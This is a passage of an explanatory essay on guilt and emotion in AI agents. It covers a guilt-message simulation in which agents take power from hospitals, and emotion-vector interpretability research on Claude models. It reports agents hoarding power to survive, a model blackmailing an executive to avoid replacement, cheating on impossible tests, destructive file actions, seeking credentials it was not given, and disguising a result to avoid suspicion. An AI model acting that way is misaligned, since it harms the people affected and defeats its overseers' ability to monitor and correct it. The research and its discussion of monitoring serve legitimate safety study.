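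The Gemini agents took far more power than they needed. In scarcity, one tap each, or four per run, would have kept them all alive. In abundance, they needed no taps but still tapped 24.7 times per run. The simulation therefore only partly tests what models do to survive, since some of them seem to have accumulated power whether or not they needed it.

### A variable called cortisol

For the guilt test, Mohammadi and Yavari chose two of the models that tapped most, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. They gave each agent a variable named cortisol, after the stress hormone. It starts at 0, cannot exceed 10, and changes every turn by the rule

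*C*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>*t*</sub> − 1) + 10 × *tap*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *tap*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the agent tapped the grid on turn *t* and 0 if it didn't. While cortisol is above a threshold, the agent's input includes the sentence "I feel a strong sense of guilt" and another about an "impulse to rectify my mistake". Mohammadi and Yavari do not give the threshold, but they chose the rate of decay so that the effect would last about three turns, which suggests a threshold of about 7.

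Suppose an agent taps on turn 4. Its cortisol is 10 on turn 5, 9 on turn 6 and 8 on turn 7, and then the message disappears. If the agent taps again on turn 6, the rule gives 9 − 1 + 10 = 18, which the cap reduces to 10. In effect, cortisol depends only on how recently the agent last tapped, so a second tap prolongs the guilt without making it stronger, and an agent that has tapped nine times gets the same message as one that has tapped once.

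The rule also has no term for making amends. An agent that apologises and gives its power away loses its guilt at the same speed as one that sits in its room for three turns. This at least avoids the problem of an agent acting to reduce its guilt, since nothing it does can reduce the guilt faster. The guilt doesn't lower the agent's power either, whereas guilt in Pereira and Han's games works by lowering an agent's payoff.

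A second variable, endorphin, represents satisfaction:

*E*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = max(0, *E*<sub>*t*</sub> − 1) + 8 × *transfer*<sub>*t*</sub> + 5 × *table*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Here *transfer*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the agent gives or receives power, and *table*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if it is at the discussion table. The cap is again 10, and a high level adds a sentence about feeling satisfied and connected to the group. Receiving power raises satisfaction as much as giving it does. An agent that sits at the table for two turns and gives nothing reaches 5 and then 9, so it may well get the same sentence.

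A further version of the program also stores a memory after each tap. It records the turn, the tap, the cortisol level, and the agent's supposed guilt and impulse to rectify the mistake. Unlike the variable, this record doesn't fade after three turns, and it shows which act the guilt is about.

### Fewer taps and more messages

With both variables active but no stored memories, the agents tapped much less. In scarcity, the transgression rate (taps divided by the number of turns the agents were running) fell from 69% to 15% for Gemini and from 60% to 13% for Qwen. All the agents survived, so they had not needed the extra taps.

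Mohammadi and Yavari describe Gemini's improvement as a 54% reduction, but 54 is the difference in percentage points. The agents averaged 8.2 taps per run instead of 36, a relative reduction of about 77%, so the 54% figure understates the improvement.

The claim that cooperative behaviour rose by over 1000% mostly reflects agents talking more. Under scarcity, Gemini's "prosocial" score rose from 0.2 to 10.94. The detailed results show that the second figure is the sum of 10.90 messages and invitations per run and 0.04 transfers of power per agent per turn. Because the score adds a count to a rate, the transfers hardly affect it. Gemini's agents made 2.3 transfers per run, up from none, and Qwen's made 0.6.

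Stored memories reduced tapping further. Qwen's average in scarcity fell to 3.9 taps, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across ten runs, which means that nine runs must have had four taps and one run had three. Four taps among four agents is an average of one each. This is about what one would expect, because the mechanism can discourage further taps only after an agent has already taken power from the hospital.

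### Removing guilt or satisfaction

A displayed emotion, like the blush of de Melo's virtual human, can leave an agent's conduct unchanged. Mohammadi and Yavari checked this by switching off each variable in turn. The averages for scarcity, in taps per run, were:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither variable | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
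| Both | 8.2 | 6.9 |

The guilt messages account for most of the effect. Satisfaction made almost no difference to Gemini, but it reduced Qwen's tapping by about a third.

Under abundance, the pattern holds for Gemini, whose agents tapped the grid 21.7 times with satisfaction only and 4.8 times with both satisfaction and guilt. It doesn't hold for Qwen, whose agents tapped 19.7 times with neither variable, 4.3 with satisfaction only, 3.9 with guilt only and 3.6 with both. Adding guilt made little difference once Qwen's agents had the satisfaction messages, possibly because satisfaction already kept them at the discussion table, where they couldn't tap the grid.

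These tests show that the messages affect conduct, but not that guilt in particular does. The guilt message also reminds the agent that it recently did something wrong. A fair comparison would give the agent an unemotional reminder at the same moment, such as "You took power from a hospital on turn 4." If this worked equally well, the guilt would add nothing. Mohammadi and Yavari did not run this comparison.

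### The same words in the prompt

They did test whether the variables were necessary at all. In the "prompt-only" condition, the standing instructions state from the first turn that the agent feels guilty and has an impulse to rectify its mistake when it taps the grid. They also state that it feels satisfied when it gives or receives power at the table. No variable rises or falls, and no message appears after a tap. These are the average numbers of taps per run:

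| Scenario and model | No guilt | Prompt only | System | System with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity, Gemini | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarcity, Qwen | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Middle, Gemini | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Middle, Qwen | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Abundance, Gemini | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Abundance, Qwen | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the prompt is far less effective than their system, citing Qwen in scarcity as an example. That is the only row in which the system without memory did much better than the prompt. The two were close or equal in the other scarcity row and both middle rows. In abundance, the prompt alone did better for both models, though Qwen's results with the prompt varied so much between runs that the difference for Qwen may be due to chance.

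The system with memory beat the prompt-only agents in five of six rows. But those agents had no stored memories of their taps, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the guilt or from the stored memories. Giving the prompt-only agents a plain list of their own taps would help separate the two.

Prompt-only agents also gave away more power, so the prompt would be the better design if generosity were the aim. They made more transfers than agents using the system without memory in every scenario. In the abundance scenario, Qwen's agents made 19.4 transfers per run with the prompt and 1.0 with the system.

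Mohammadi and Yavari also object that the prompt encourages what they call "transactional morality". Agents that knew about the guilt in advance sometimes planned for it instead of avoiding the act that caused it. One Gemini agent decided to tap the grid "despite the guilt it will cause" and then go to the discussion table to relieve the guilt by giving power away.

They say agents in their system never plan around guilt messages because the guilt arrives only after the act. That explains why an agent can't plan around its first guilt message, but not why it couldn't plan around the next one, especially if a stored memory describes how guilty it felt last time. They support the contrast with excerpts from the agents' reasoning but don't count how often such planning occurred in either condition.

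Guilt isn't obviously more authentic when it comes as a surprise, either. In Frank's shop example, anticipated guilt keeps the honest applicant from stealing. The planning agents also knew that guilt would follow, but their mistake was thinking that a later gift would make the tap acceptable.

### Who taught the agents to make amends?

After tapping, agents in the guilt condition apologised, invited others to talk and sometimes gave power away. Mohammadi and Yavari stress that the agents found these forms of repair without explicit instruction. But the guilt message itself mentions an impulse to rectify the mistake, so it is unsurprising that the agents tried to do so. One agent closely repeated the message's wording when it wrote that its cortisol was "driving me to rectify this mistake".

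The claim is partly right, since the message doesn't mention apologies, invitations or transfers. The agents had to connect the general aim of repair with the actions available. But they had only seven kinds of action, and only talking, inviting and giving power involved other agents.

None of the actions could help the people in the hospitals. An agent couldn't return power to the grid. It could only give power to other agents, some of which may have been tapping the grid too. One agent planned to share its power with the others "to compensate for the harm I caused", although they weren't the ones it had harmed.

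The test would be better if the message mentioned guilt without mentioning repair, and if the simulation let agents give power back to the grid. An agent that then returned the power would have worked out for itself that it should make amends and to whom. Gerpe's *The Pro-Action Operator* describes a design closer to the first change, in which the prompt includes a summary of the agent's regulatory state but doesn't directly prescribe any action. Gerpe tests this design in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. However, the state regulates when to act or wait, and isn't guilt.

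The program detects wrongdoing by checking for one action that a programmer has marked as forbidden. If it can detect a tap reliably enough to send a guilt message, it could protect the hospitals more simply by blocking the tap, as Arkin's governor blocks a prohibited attack. Guilt messages would be more useful for harms that a program can recognise only afterwards. Mohammadi and Yavari list the fixed definition of wrongdoing as a limitation, and want future agents to identify unethical acts for themselves.

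### Remorse and acceptability

Guilt messages are based on the assumption that putting an emotion into a model's input will push its choices in the right direction. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) studied how emotion words affect models' moral judgments. They took 4,678 morally disputed situations from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote a version of each with a positive emotion and a version with a negative one. For example, "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" was paired with "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models then rated every version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

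Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them. The small model Qwen-3-8B shifted the most, by +1.21 points with positive emotions and −1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1 shifted by only +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini 3 Flash rated acts slightly lower with either kind of emotion.

Saim and Jiang also tested models on 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion sometimes made a model rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. The highest rate was 20% of groups, for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions, compared with only 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

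Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse tended to make the models rate acts as more acceptable. In situations where most people agree on the verdict, it raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by an average of 1.79 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.76. Saim and Jiang suggest that models have learned to treat remorse as a sign that a person recognises her wrongdoing, which often leads others to forgive her.

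This is a good reason to think better of the person, but not of the act. The puppy's buyer did the same thing whether or not she feels bad about it. If anything, her remorse is evidence that she thinks the act was wrong. The models may have been rating the person and the act together, which people do too. Four human annotators rated 100 of the situations, and remorse raised acceptability for all of them.

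Some of the effect may come from the method. GPT-5.1 chose the emotions to suit each situation, so remorse may have gone mostly to acts with low ratings, which had more room to rise. The models were also told to consider how much the added emotions changed acceptability, which encourages them to find a change. The human comparison had only four annotators, and only one of them showed the pattern that most models did. On average, people's ratings rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones.

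If the result holds, it suggests that guilt messages carry a risk. A model that rates an act as more acceptable when the person doing it feels remorse might also rate its own taps as more acceptable once its input states that it feels guilty. The agents' overall behaviour in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation shows that any such effect was weaker than the message's deterrent effect, but it might still help explain why some agents tapped while announcing how guilty they felt. Nobody asked those agents to rate their own acts, though this would be easy to do before and after the message.

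### Asking a model how it feels

In Saim and Jiang's work, the emotions belonged to the person in the story. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked models to report their own emotions and tested whether the reports affected what the models did.

The experiments used a game about fairness. One player divides 30 points with another, either equally or unequally, up to a split of 20 to 10. An observer with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's points to zero, and gains nothing by doing so. In the main study, 1,017 people played 60 rounds each as the observer. So did 4,068 model agents, 1,017 each from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with descriptions matched to the human participants. After seeing each split, the observer reported how positive or negative it felt, on a scale from −100 to 100, and how strong the feeling was.

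Observers were more likely to punish an unfair split when they reported more negative feelings. With the cost held constant, the correlation between reported positive feeling and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

A correlation could arise because unfairness produces both the report and the punishment. So Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking about emotion. Asking for a report made punishment more likely, and the increase was larger in the models than in people, except in o3-mini, where it was about the same. They estimate that asking roughly doubled the odds that a person would punish and multiplied the odds for DeepSeek-R1 by more than five.

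Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that something like an emotional state mediates the models' decisions. They argue that the experiment shows the models didn't merely learn the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, but it doesn't seem to rule this out. Many stories describe angry people punishing those who angered them, so a model that has just written "valence: −80" may punish because that is how such a text usually continues. The experiment shows that a written report of emotion changes the choice that follows it, but not that the model had an emotion-like state before anyone asked.

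Asking for the emotion report may also have increased punishment. Liu and colleagues gave some people a maths problem instead, with the same kind of answer grid, and these people did not punish more than before. This supports their interpretation for people, but they report no such results for the models. A model might punish more because the word "emotion" makes the situation seem dramatic, whatever number it writes.

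The models' punishment was also less proportionate than people's. People punished more as splits became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split and then stayed high, so they treated a one-point shift much like a five-point one. Cost generally affected the models less, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher. The points were worth a small amount of money to the people and nothing to the models, which may explain part of the difference. But asking for an emotion report made the models even less sensitive to cost and more likely to punish slight unfairness.

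The cortisol message has the same wording for one tap or nine, and a model that reads it may respond to the word "guilt" more than to the size of the wrong. This matters for any design that puts emotions into text. It did little harm in the simulation, because less tapping was always better. In a hospital, an agent that reacted with equally strong guilt to a five-minute delay and a fatal overdose would be hard to work with.

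### Newer models under pressure

Newer models have replaced those in the guilt test and the four that Liu and colleagues used. In Saim and Jiang's study, the more capable models reacted less to emotion words, so guilt messages might affect newer models less. Newer models might also tap the grid less to begin with.

More recent work has studied pressure to survive, which is only half of Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment. In one case from *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent managing a company's financial records learns that the company will dismiss it if losses continue. The study concludes that models may take risky actions under such pressure. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models chose harmful memes more often under economic pressure, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. The frontier models also mentioned the harm much less often in their reasoning.

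A guilt message could plausibly change that kind of silence, since it puts the wrongdoing back into the text that the model reads before it acts. Researchers could add one to the meme experiment and compare it with a plain reminder of the harm to see whether the word "guilt" makes any difference. They would still be studying an emotion that someone wrote into the input. Finding out whether a model has emotion-like states of its own would require examining its internal activations, which none of these experiments did.

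## Emotion representations that language models learn in training

In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, a separate program wrote sentences about guilt into the agents' input. A language model may also learn to represent guilt internally, without anyone designing it to. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such representations in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They found representations of 171 emotion concepts, including guilt, and showed that some of these affect what the model does.

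Anthropic's model developed its representations of emotions during training, without anyone programming them in. Language models first learn to predict text, most of which people wrote, and a person's emotions help predict what she will say next. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example that a character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Developers then train the model to play one character, the assistant, but they can't specify how it should behave in every situation. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

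### From stories to vectors

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates in each layer. For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a vector, a direction in which the activations shift when the text involves that emotion.

They had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories about guilt and about 205,000 in total. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. The vector for an emotion *e* is

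**v**<sub>*e*</sub> = **m**<sub>*e*</sub> − **m**,

where **m**<sub>*e*</sub> is the average for that emotion's stories and **m** is the average across all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short stories.

The vectors still contained some patterns unrelated to emotion, so the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the main directions in which its activations varied. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variation and removed them from every vector.

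Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token, and their average was (5, 4) for guilt and (3, 1) across all emotions. The difference is (2, 3). If the second number varies a lot among neutral texts, perhaps because it depends on how formal the writing is, the researchers remove it and keep (2, 0). They can then measure guilt in a new text by the size of its first number, or steer the model by adding a multiple of (2, 0) to its activations as it runs.

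When the researchers tested the vectors on large collections of other text, each vector was most active on passages that clearly illustrated its emotion. They also wrote messages from a user who had taken Tylenol (paracetamol), changing only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to what a text means, not just to emotional words.

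### Choosing between activities

The researchers then tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose one from every pair, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector.

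To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, a vector's effect under steering closely followed its original correlation with preference (*r* = 0.85).

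The model only had to choose between the letters A and B, and never had to do the activities. A later test of four models, using 3,600 more realistic tasks, gave a less clear result. Anthropic described it in the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The models' preferred tasks tended to activate vectors for intense emotions, including both "alarmed" and "ecstatic". Preference was much less closely related to how pleasant the emotions were, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.22.

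For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strongest negative correlations was with the "compassionate" vector, at −0.57. All four models showed some preference for high-stakes requests from users who needed support, so this correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the model avoids people in need. A vector's name alone is not enough to predict how a model will behave.

### Blackmail and cheating

The study's best-known experiment casts the model as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does.

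The "desperate" vector was active when the model read desperate emails from other people. It became active again as the model reasoned about its own situation, and peaked as the model noted that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail.

To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers steered the model. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that raising the "desperate" vector while suppressing the "calm" vector increased the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. Anthropic describes each vector's effect separately, and those effects go in the same directions.

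Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but a large increase led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also led to more blackmail.

A second set of tests used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Steering with "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

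When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and its text was full of outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. The researchers added no words about emotion, and in some runs the model wrote none. This is an advantage over experiments in which models read or write about emotions. Liu and colleagues' models, for example, may have punished unfairness because they had just written that they felt bad.

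The effects aren't all harmful. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* describes a case in which the "desperate" vector activated when the model had used much of its computing budget, and the model then decided to work more efficiently. The essay also reports that activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. A loving friend would usually correct them. If Slote is right that moral approval grows out of warmth towards others, the "loving" vector doesn't seem to supply the right kind of warmth.

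### What the "guilty" vector does

There is much less evidence about guilt. The "guilty" vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed", so it doesn't clearly separate guilt from shame. The researchers also checked the vector on a message that didn't name guilt but implied that the user, not the model, felt it. The user had gone to a party and forgotten to call their mother on her birthday.

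Anthropic's account of the blackmail and cheating experiments covers the vectors for "desperate", "calm", "anger" and "nervous", but not the one for "guilty". There seems to be no published result showing that the "guilty" vector makes a model hold back, confess or repair any harm. Without one, the study shows that the model represents guilt, but not that this representation affects the model's behavior as guilt would.

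The closest thing to a test happened by accident during the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic was monitoring the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate patterns, called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In one episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, and it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model was considering emptying them.

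If this was a form of guilt, it came before the act and didn't prevent it. It may also have been unwarranted, since the task called for deleting the files and emptying them was a valid solution. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

Despite this episode, the feature may sometimes restrain the model. Anthropic designed its monitoring to find worrying behaviour, so it would tend to miss cases where the feature was active and the model left the files alone. Counting those cases would be more informative than finding further failures.

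Another experiment on Mythos Preview did make the model more restrained. The model had been searching a computer's memory for credentials that nobody had given it. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that a high level of the feature engages a "guilt/refusal circuit".

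Little evidence supports the guilt half of that name. The three emotion vectors most similar to the feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but even these had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Haidt put anger and disgust among the emotions with which people condemn others. The model may have refused because it treated the task as objectionable, without representing any guilt about its own conduct.

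A third episode shows a hint of repair. A broken tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around it. Near the end, the "sorry" vector rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology for having no answer. But the broken tool wasn't the model's fault, and the vector may have risen simply because the text was an apology.

Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether a model's "guilty" representation leads it to repair harm. They could set up a task in which the model overwrites a colleague's file against instructions while a backup still exists, strengthen "guilty" in some runs and "sad" in others, and count how often the model tells the user and restores the file. Weakening "guilty" would show whether the repairs the model makes without intervention depend on that representation.

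In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a more recent model, Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal representations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. A person who knew she was doing wrong and carried on untroubled would be making the judgment that normally goes with guilt without having the motivation that normally goes with it.

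### Whose guilt is it?

Guilt is about one's own act, but an emotion vector represents whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and doesn't by itself show whose emotion it is. If Claude writes a story about a thief, the "guilty" vector may represent the thief's guilt for a few paragraphs and then go back to representing the assistant's emotions.

Whose emotion a reading reflects depends partly on where in the text it is taken. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as one from a user who is ignoring chest pains. Readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those just before the reply (*r* = 0.11). Readings just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional content, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. In every case, activation of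 the "loving" vector rose before the assistant answered.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also highlights the finding that the model has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and of the other speaker. Asada hoped that a robot would gradually develop a similar distinction between its own distress and someone else's. But the present speaker is whoever is speaking in the text, which could be any character in a novel. The paper says the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

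Sofroniew and colleagues also found no persistent activity that represents the assistant's emotional state. The driver who knocked down the cyclist still feels guilty the next morning, even if she spent the evening watching a comedy. The researchers point out that a language model might keep track of emotions by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation. It could then work out again that it has done something wrong. This would resemble the stored memories in Mohammadi and Yavari's system, and the model could no longer do it if the text were lost.

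The researchers are clear that none of this shows whether the model experiences anything.

### Emotions or situations?

The vectors might represent features of a situation rather than emotions. Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that models mainly represent features such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether a step can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so a method that starts from stories about desperation will find a direction that partly matches "an agent running out of options". Steering along that direction can change behaviour even if the model has no representation that works like desperation.

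The same could be true of guilt. The "guilty" vector might represent a situation in which someone has broken a rule and others may find out. Researchers could check this with pairs of stories about the same wrong, in which one wrongdoer is remorseful and the other isn't. If the vector is equally active in both, it represents the wrongdoing rather than guilt.

Peiris draws on the Mythos Preview system card, which also reports experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Steering with frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Peiris argues that paranoia and perfectionism are quite different, and that their shared effect makes sense if both put the model in a context that calls for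 care. This is possible, but a person might also check her work twice out of either anxiety or conscientiousness, and that shared effect doesn't mean anxiety isn't an emotion.

Another of Peiris's examples is less persuasive. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose when Mythos Preview presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris considers anomalous for a functional emotion because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often delighted with proofs that turn out to be wrong, because their satisfaction depends on what they believe they have achieved.

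In one episode, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it, and deliberately widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Anthropic reported that features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, but gave no readings for the emotion vectors. The best part of Peiris's argument is the proposal to take those readings. If they are flat while the concealment features are strongly active, whatever drives the concealment lies outside the emotion vectors. The "guilty" vector would be especially interesting, since many people who hide their cheating feel guilty about it.

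### What emotions do in organisms

In their June 2026 critique, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "functional" because they think the study covers only a fragment of what emotions do. They don't object that Claude lacks a face, a racing heart or conscious feelings.

On their account, emotions have two functions. One is to interpret situations through appraisal, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. The other is to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear narrows her attention, speeds up decisions about threats and affects what she remembers. Anger makes her more ready to confront people and more sensitive to broken norms. Guilt motivates her to make amends. These changes last longer than a reflex but fade once the situation is over.

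Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude responds flexibly to the emotional significance of a conversation, which is part of the interpreting function. But they doubt that a consistent vector for each emotion is evidence of an emotion. Brain-imaging research has not found a consistent signature for fear or anger, and the patterns vary between people and occasions. They think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word than an emotion.

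This argument seems weak. The researchers produced each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would give a single direction even if the individual cases varied widely. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the critics' own view that emotions need no specific physical form. They think a threatened crowd, for example, can have a collective fear that no single body contains. If a crowd can be afraid without a human brain's pattern of activity, it's unclear why a language model would need that pattern.

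Their stronger argument is that Claude's emotion representations change what it writes in the same way as anything else in the text does, without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or shifting its motivation. Each pass through the network has the same structure, whatever emotion the text involves.

But a brain's wiring doesn't change much in the first second of fear either, while the activity passing through it does. In Claude's type of network, how much the model draws on each earlier word depends on its activations, so steering could shift its attention. Goldenberg and Gross themselves complain that the study measured outputs and not processing, so the study can't show that the processing stays the same.

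Steering Mythos Preview with emotion vectors changed whether the model stopped to deliberate before acting, which is at least a change in how it reaches decisions. Anthropic also averaged 40 cases in which the model kept writing a different word from the one it intended. Vectors such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first error, stayed high while the errors continued, and returned to normal when the model recovered. This roughly matches the timing Goldenberg and Gross describe, though Peiris could reply that the situation lasted just as long.

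For guilt, their standard seems about right. They want evidence of lasting changes in several kinds of processing, not just a shift in next-word probability. A model with functional guilt should attend more to the person it has harmed, become more cautious about similar acts, and keep trying to put things right after the conversation has moved on. Nobody seems to have tested a model for all three changes together.

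### Monitoring and shaping emotional responses

Among other uses for the vectors, Anthropic proposes that developers could monitor them and look more closely at a model's output whenever "desperate" or "panic" spikes. Because desperation might precede many kinds of bad behaviour, monitoring it could catch some that the writers of a list of forbidden behaviours didn't think of. *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary by Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, describes such uses as a kind of "psychiatric monitoring and intervention".

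A monitor of this kind would miss a lot if it looked only for negative emotions such as desperation. Before Mythos Preview's destructive actions, the positive vectors were on average more active than usual and the negative ones less active. If Peiris is right about concealment, emotion readings may also miss some of the most important cases.

Developers could also try to change the emotional responses themselves. Anthropic suggests teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, and choosing training texts that show resilience under pressure, composed empathy, and warmth with appropriate boundaries. The later stages of Sonnet 4.5's training already changed these responses, making vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

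Expressed emotion has also changed between models. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 apologised normally for a mistake but became more and more distressed if the user kept criticising them for it. They also sometimes took on the distress of upset users. Later models mostly stay calm and supportive. Both changes look like improvements, because guilt shouldn't grow each time the same complaint is repeated, and a distressed user is probably better off with a calm helper.

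Training a model to be calm in every situation may remove something useful. Reducing the "nervous" representation led to more blackmail, and increasing the "peaceful" one led to more destruction. Guilt restrains people partly by being unpleasant. If models learn a working form of guilt from human writing, training them against unpleasant states in general could weaken it before anyone knows what it does.

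Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, and that it could then learn to conceal other things too. What a model expresses is already an imperfect guide to its representations. When Mythos Preview answered 450 questions about its own circumstances, readings from its emotion vectors had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.46 with another model's ratings of the emotions in its answers. These low correlations don't prove concealment, because the vectors also respond to emotions that the text only mentions.

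Training on the readings themselves could be worse. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping its "desperate" reading low during difficult programming tasks, the model might learn to cope better with failure. Or it might learn to represent the same pressure in a direction that the vector doesn't measure, and cheat as before. The developer could then no longer use the reading to detect the problem. Anthropic says that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. It did use signs of negative affect to find and fix badly designed training tasks, which seems much safer.

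Self-reports have the same weakness. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Mowshowitz thinks Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them, though he says nobody knows exactly what happened. If a developer rewards particular answers about guilt, those answers stop being good evidence of guilt. If the developer penalises a model for writing that it shouldn't have emptied the files, the model may simply stop writing it.

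## How the designs compare on the sentimentalist requirements

Researchers have called a running total in a robot, a penalty in a game and a sentence in a language model's input "guilt". The table compares these with the other designs. The row on empathy describes Yoshida and Man's simulated agents, because Asada's robot was mostly a plan. Cogley's row describes a definition, since nobody has built his robot.

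| Design | What triggers the state | What it represents | How long it lasts | What it changes | Does repair follow? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robot's guilt variable | Damage beyond the forecast, or criticism from its own side | A total of excess damage | The rest of the mission | Which weapons work | No | One simulated demonstration |
| Guilt in repeated games | The agent's own defection, sometimes depending on the partner | A loss of payoff | Until the agent pays | Its payoff and, in some strategies, its later moves | Only in models where an apology includes compensation | In simulations |
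| EMA | Harm to someone that the agent caused | A particular outcome and its cause | Until the record or the blame changes | The coping strategy | Yes, if it is likely to work | Against people's reactions, not for moral conduct |
| Shared hunger | A partner's low energy | The partner's need, added to the agent's own | As long as the need | What the agent learns to do | It feeds the partner, though it has done no wrong | In simulations, with and without empathy |
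| Cogley's machine guilt | Blame | A wrong act and how serious it was | Not specified | How the robot evaluates actions | Not required | Not built |
| Guilt messages | Tapping the city grid | A recent tap | About three turns | The text that the model reads | Apologies and some gifts, but to other agents | In simulations, with and without guilt |
| Claude's "guilty" vector | Text that involves guilt | The concept of guilt, whoever is guilty | As long as guilt is relevant to the text | The chance of words like "guilt" | Not shown | Apparently not for effects on conduct |

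### Object

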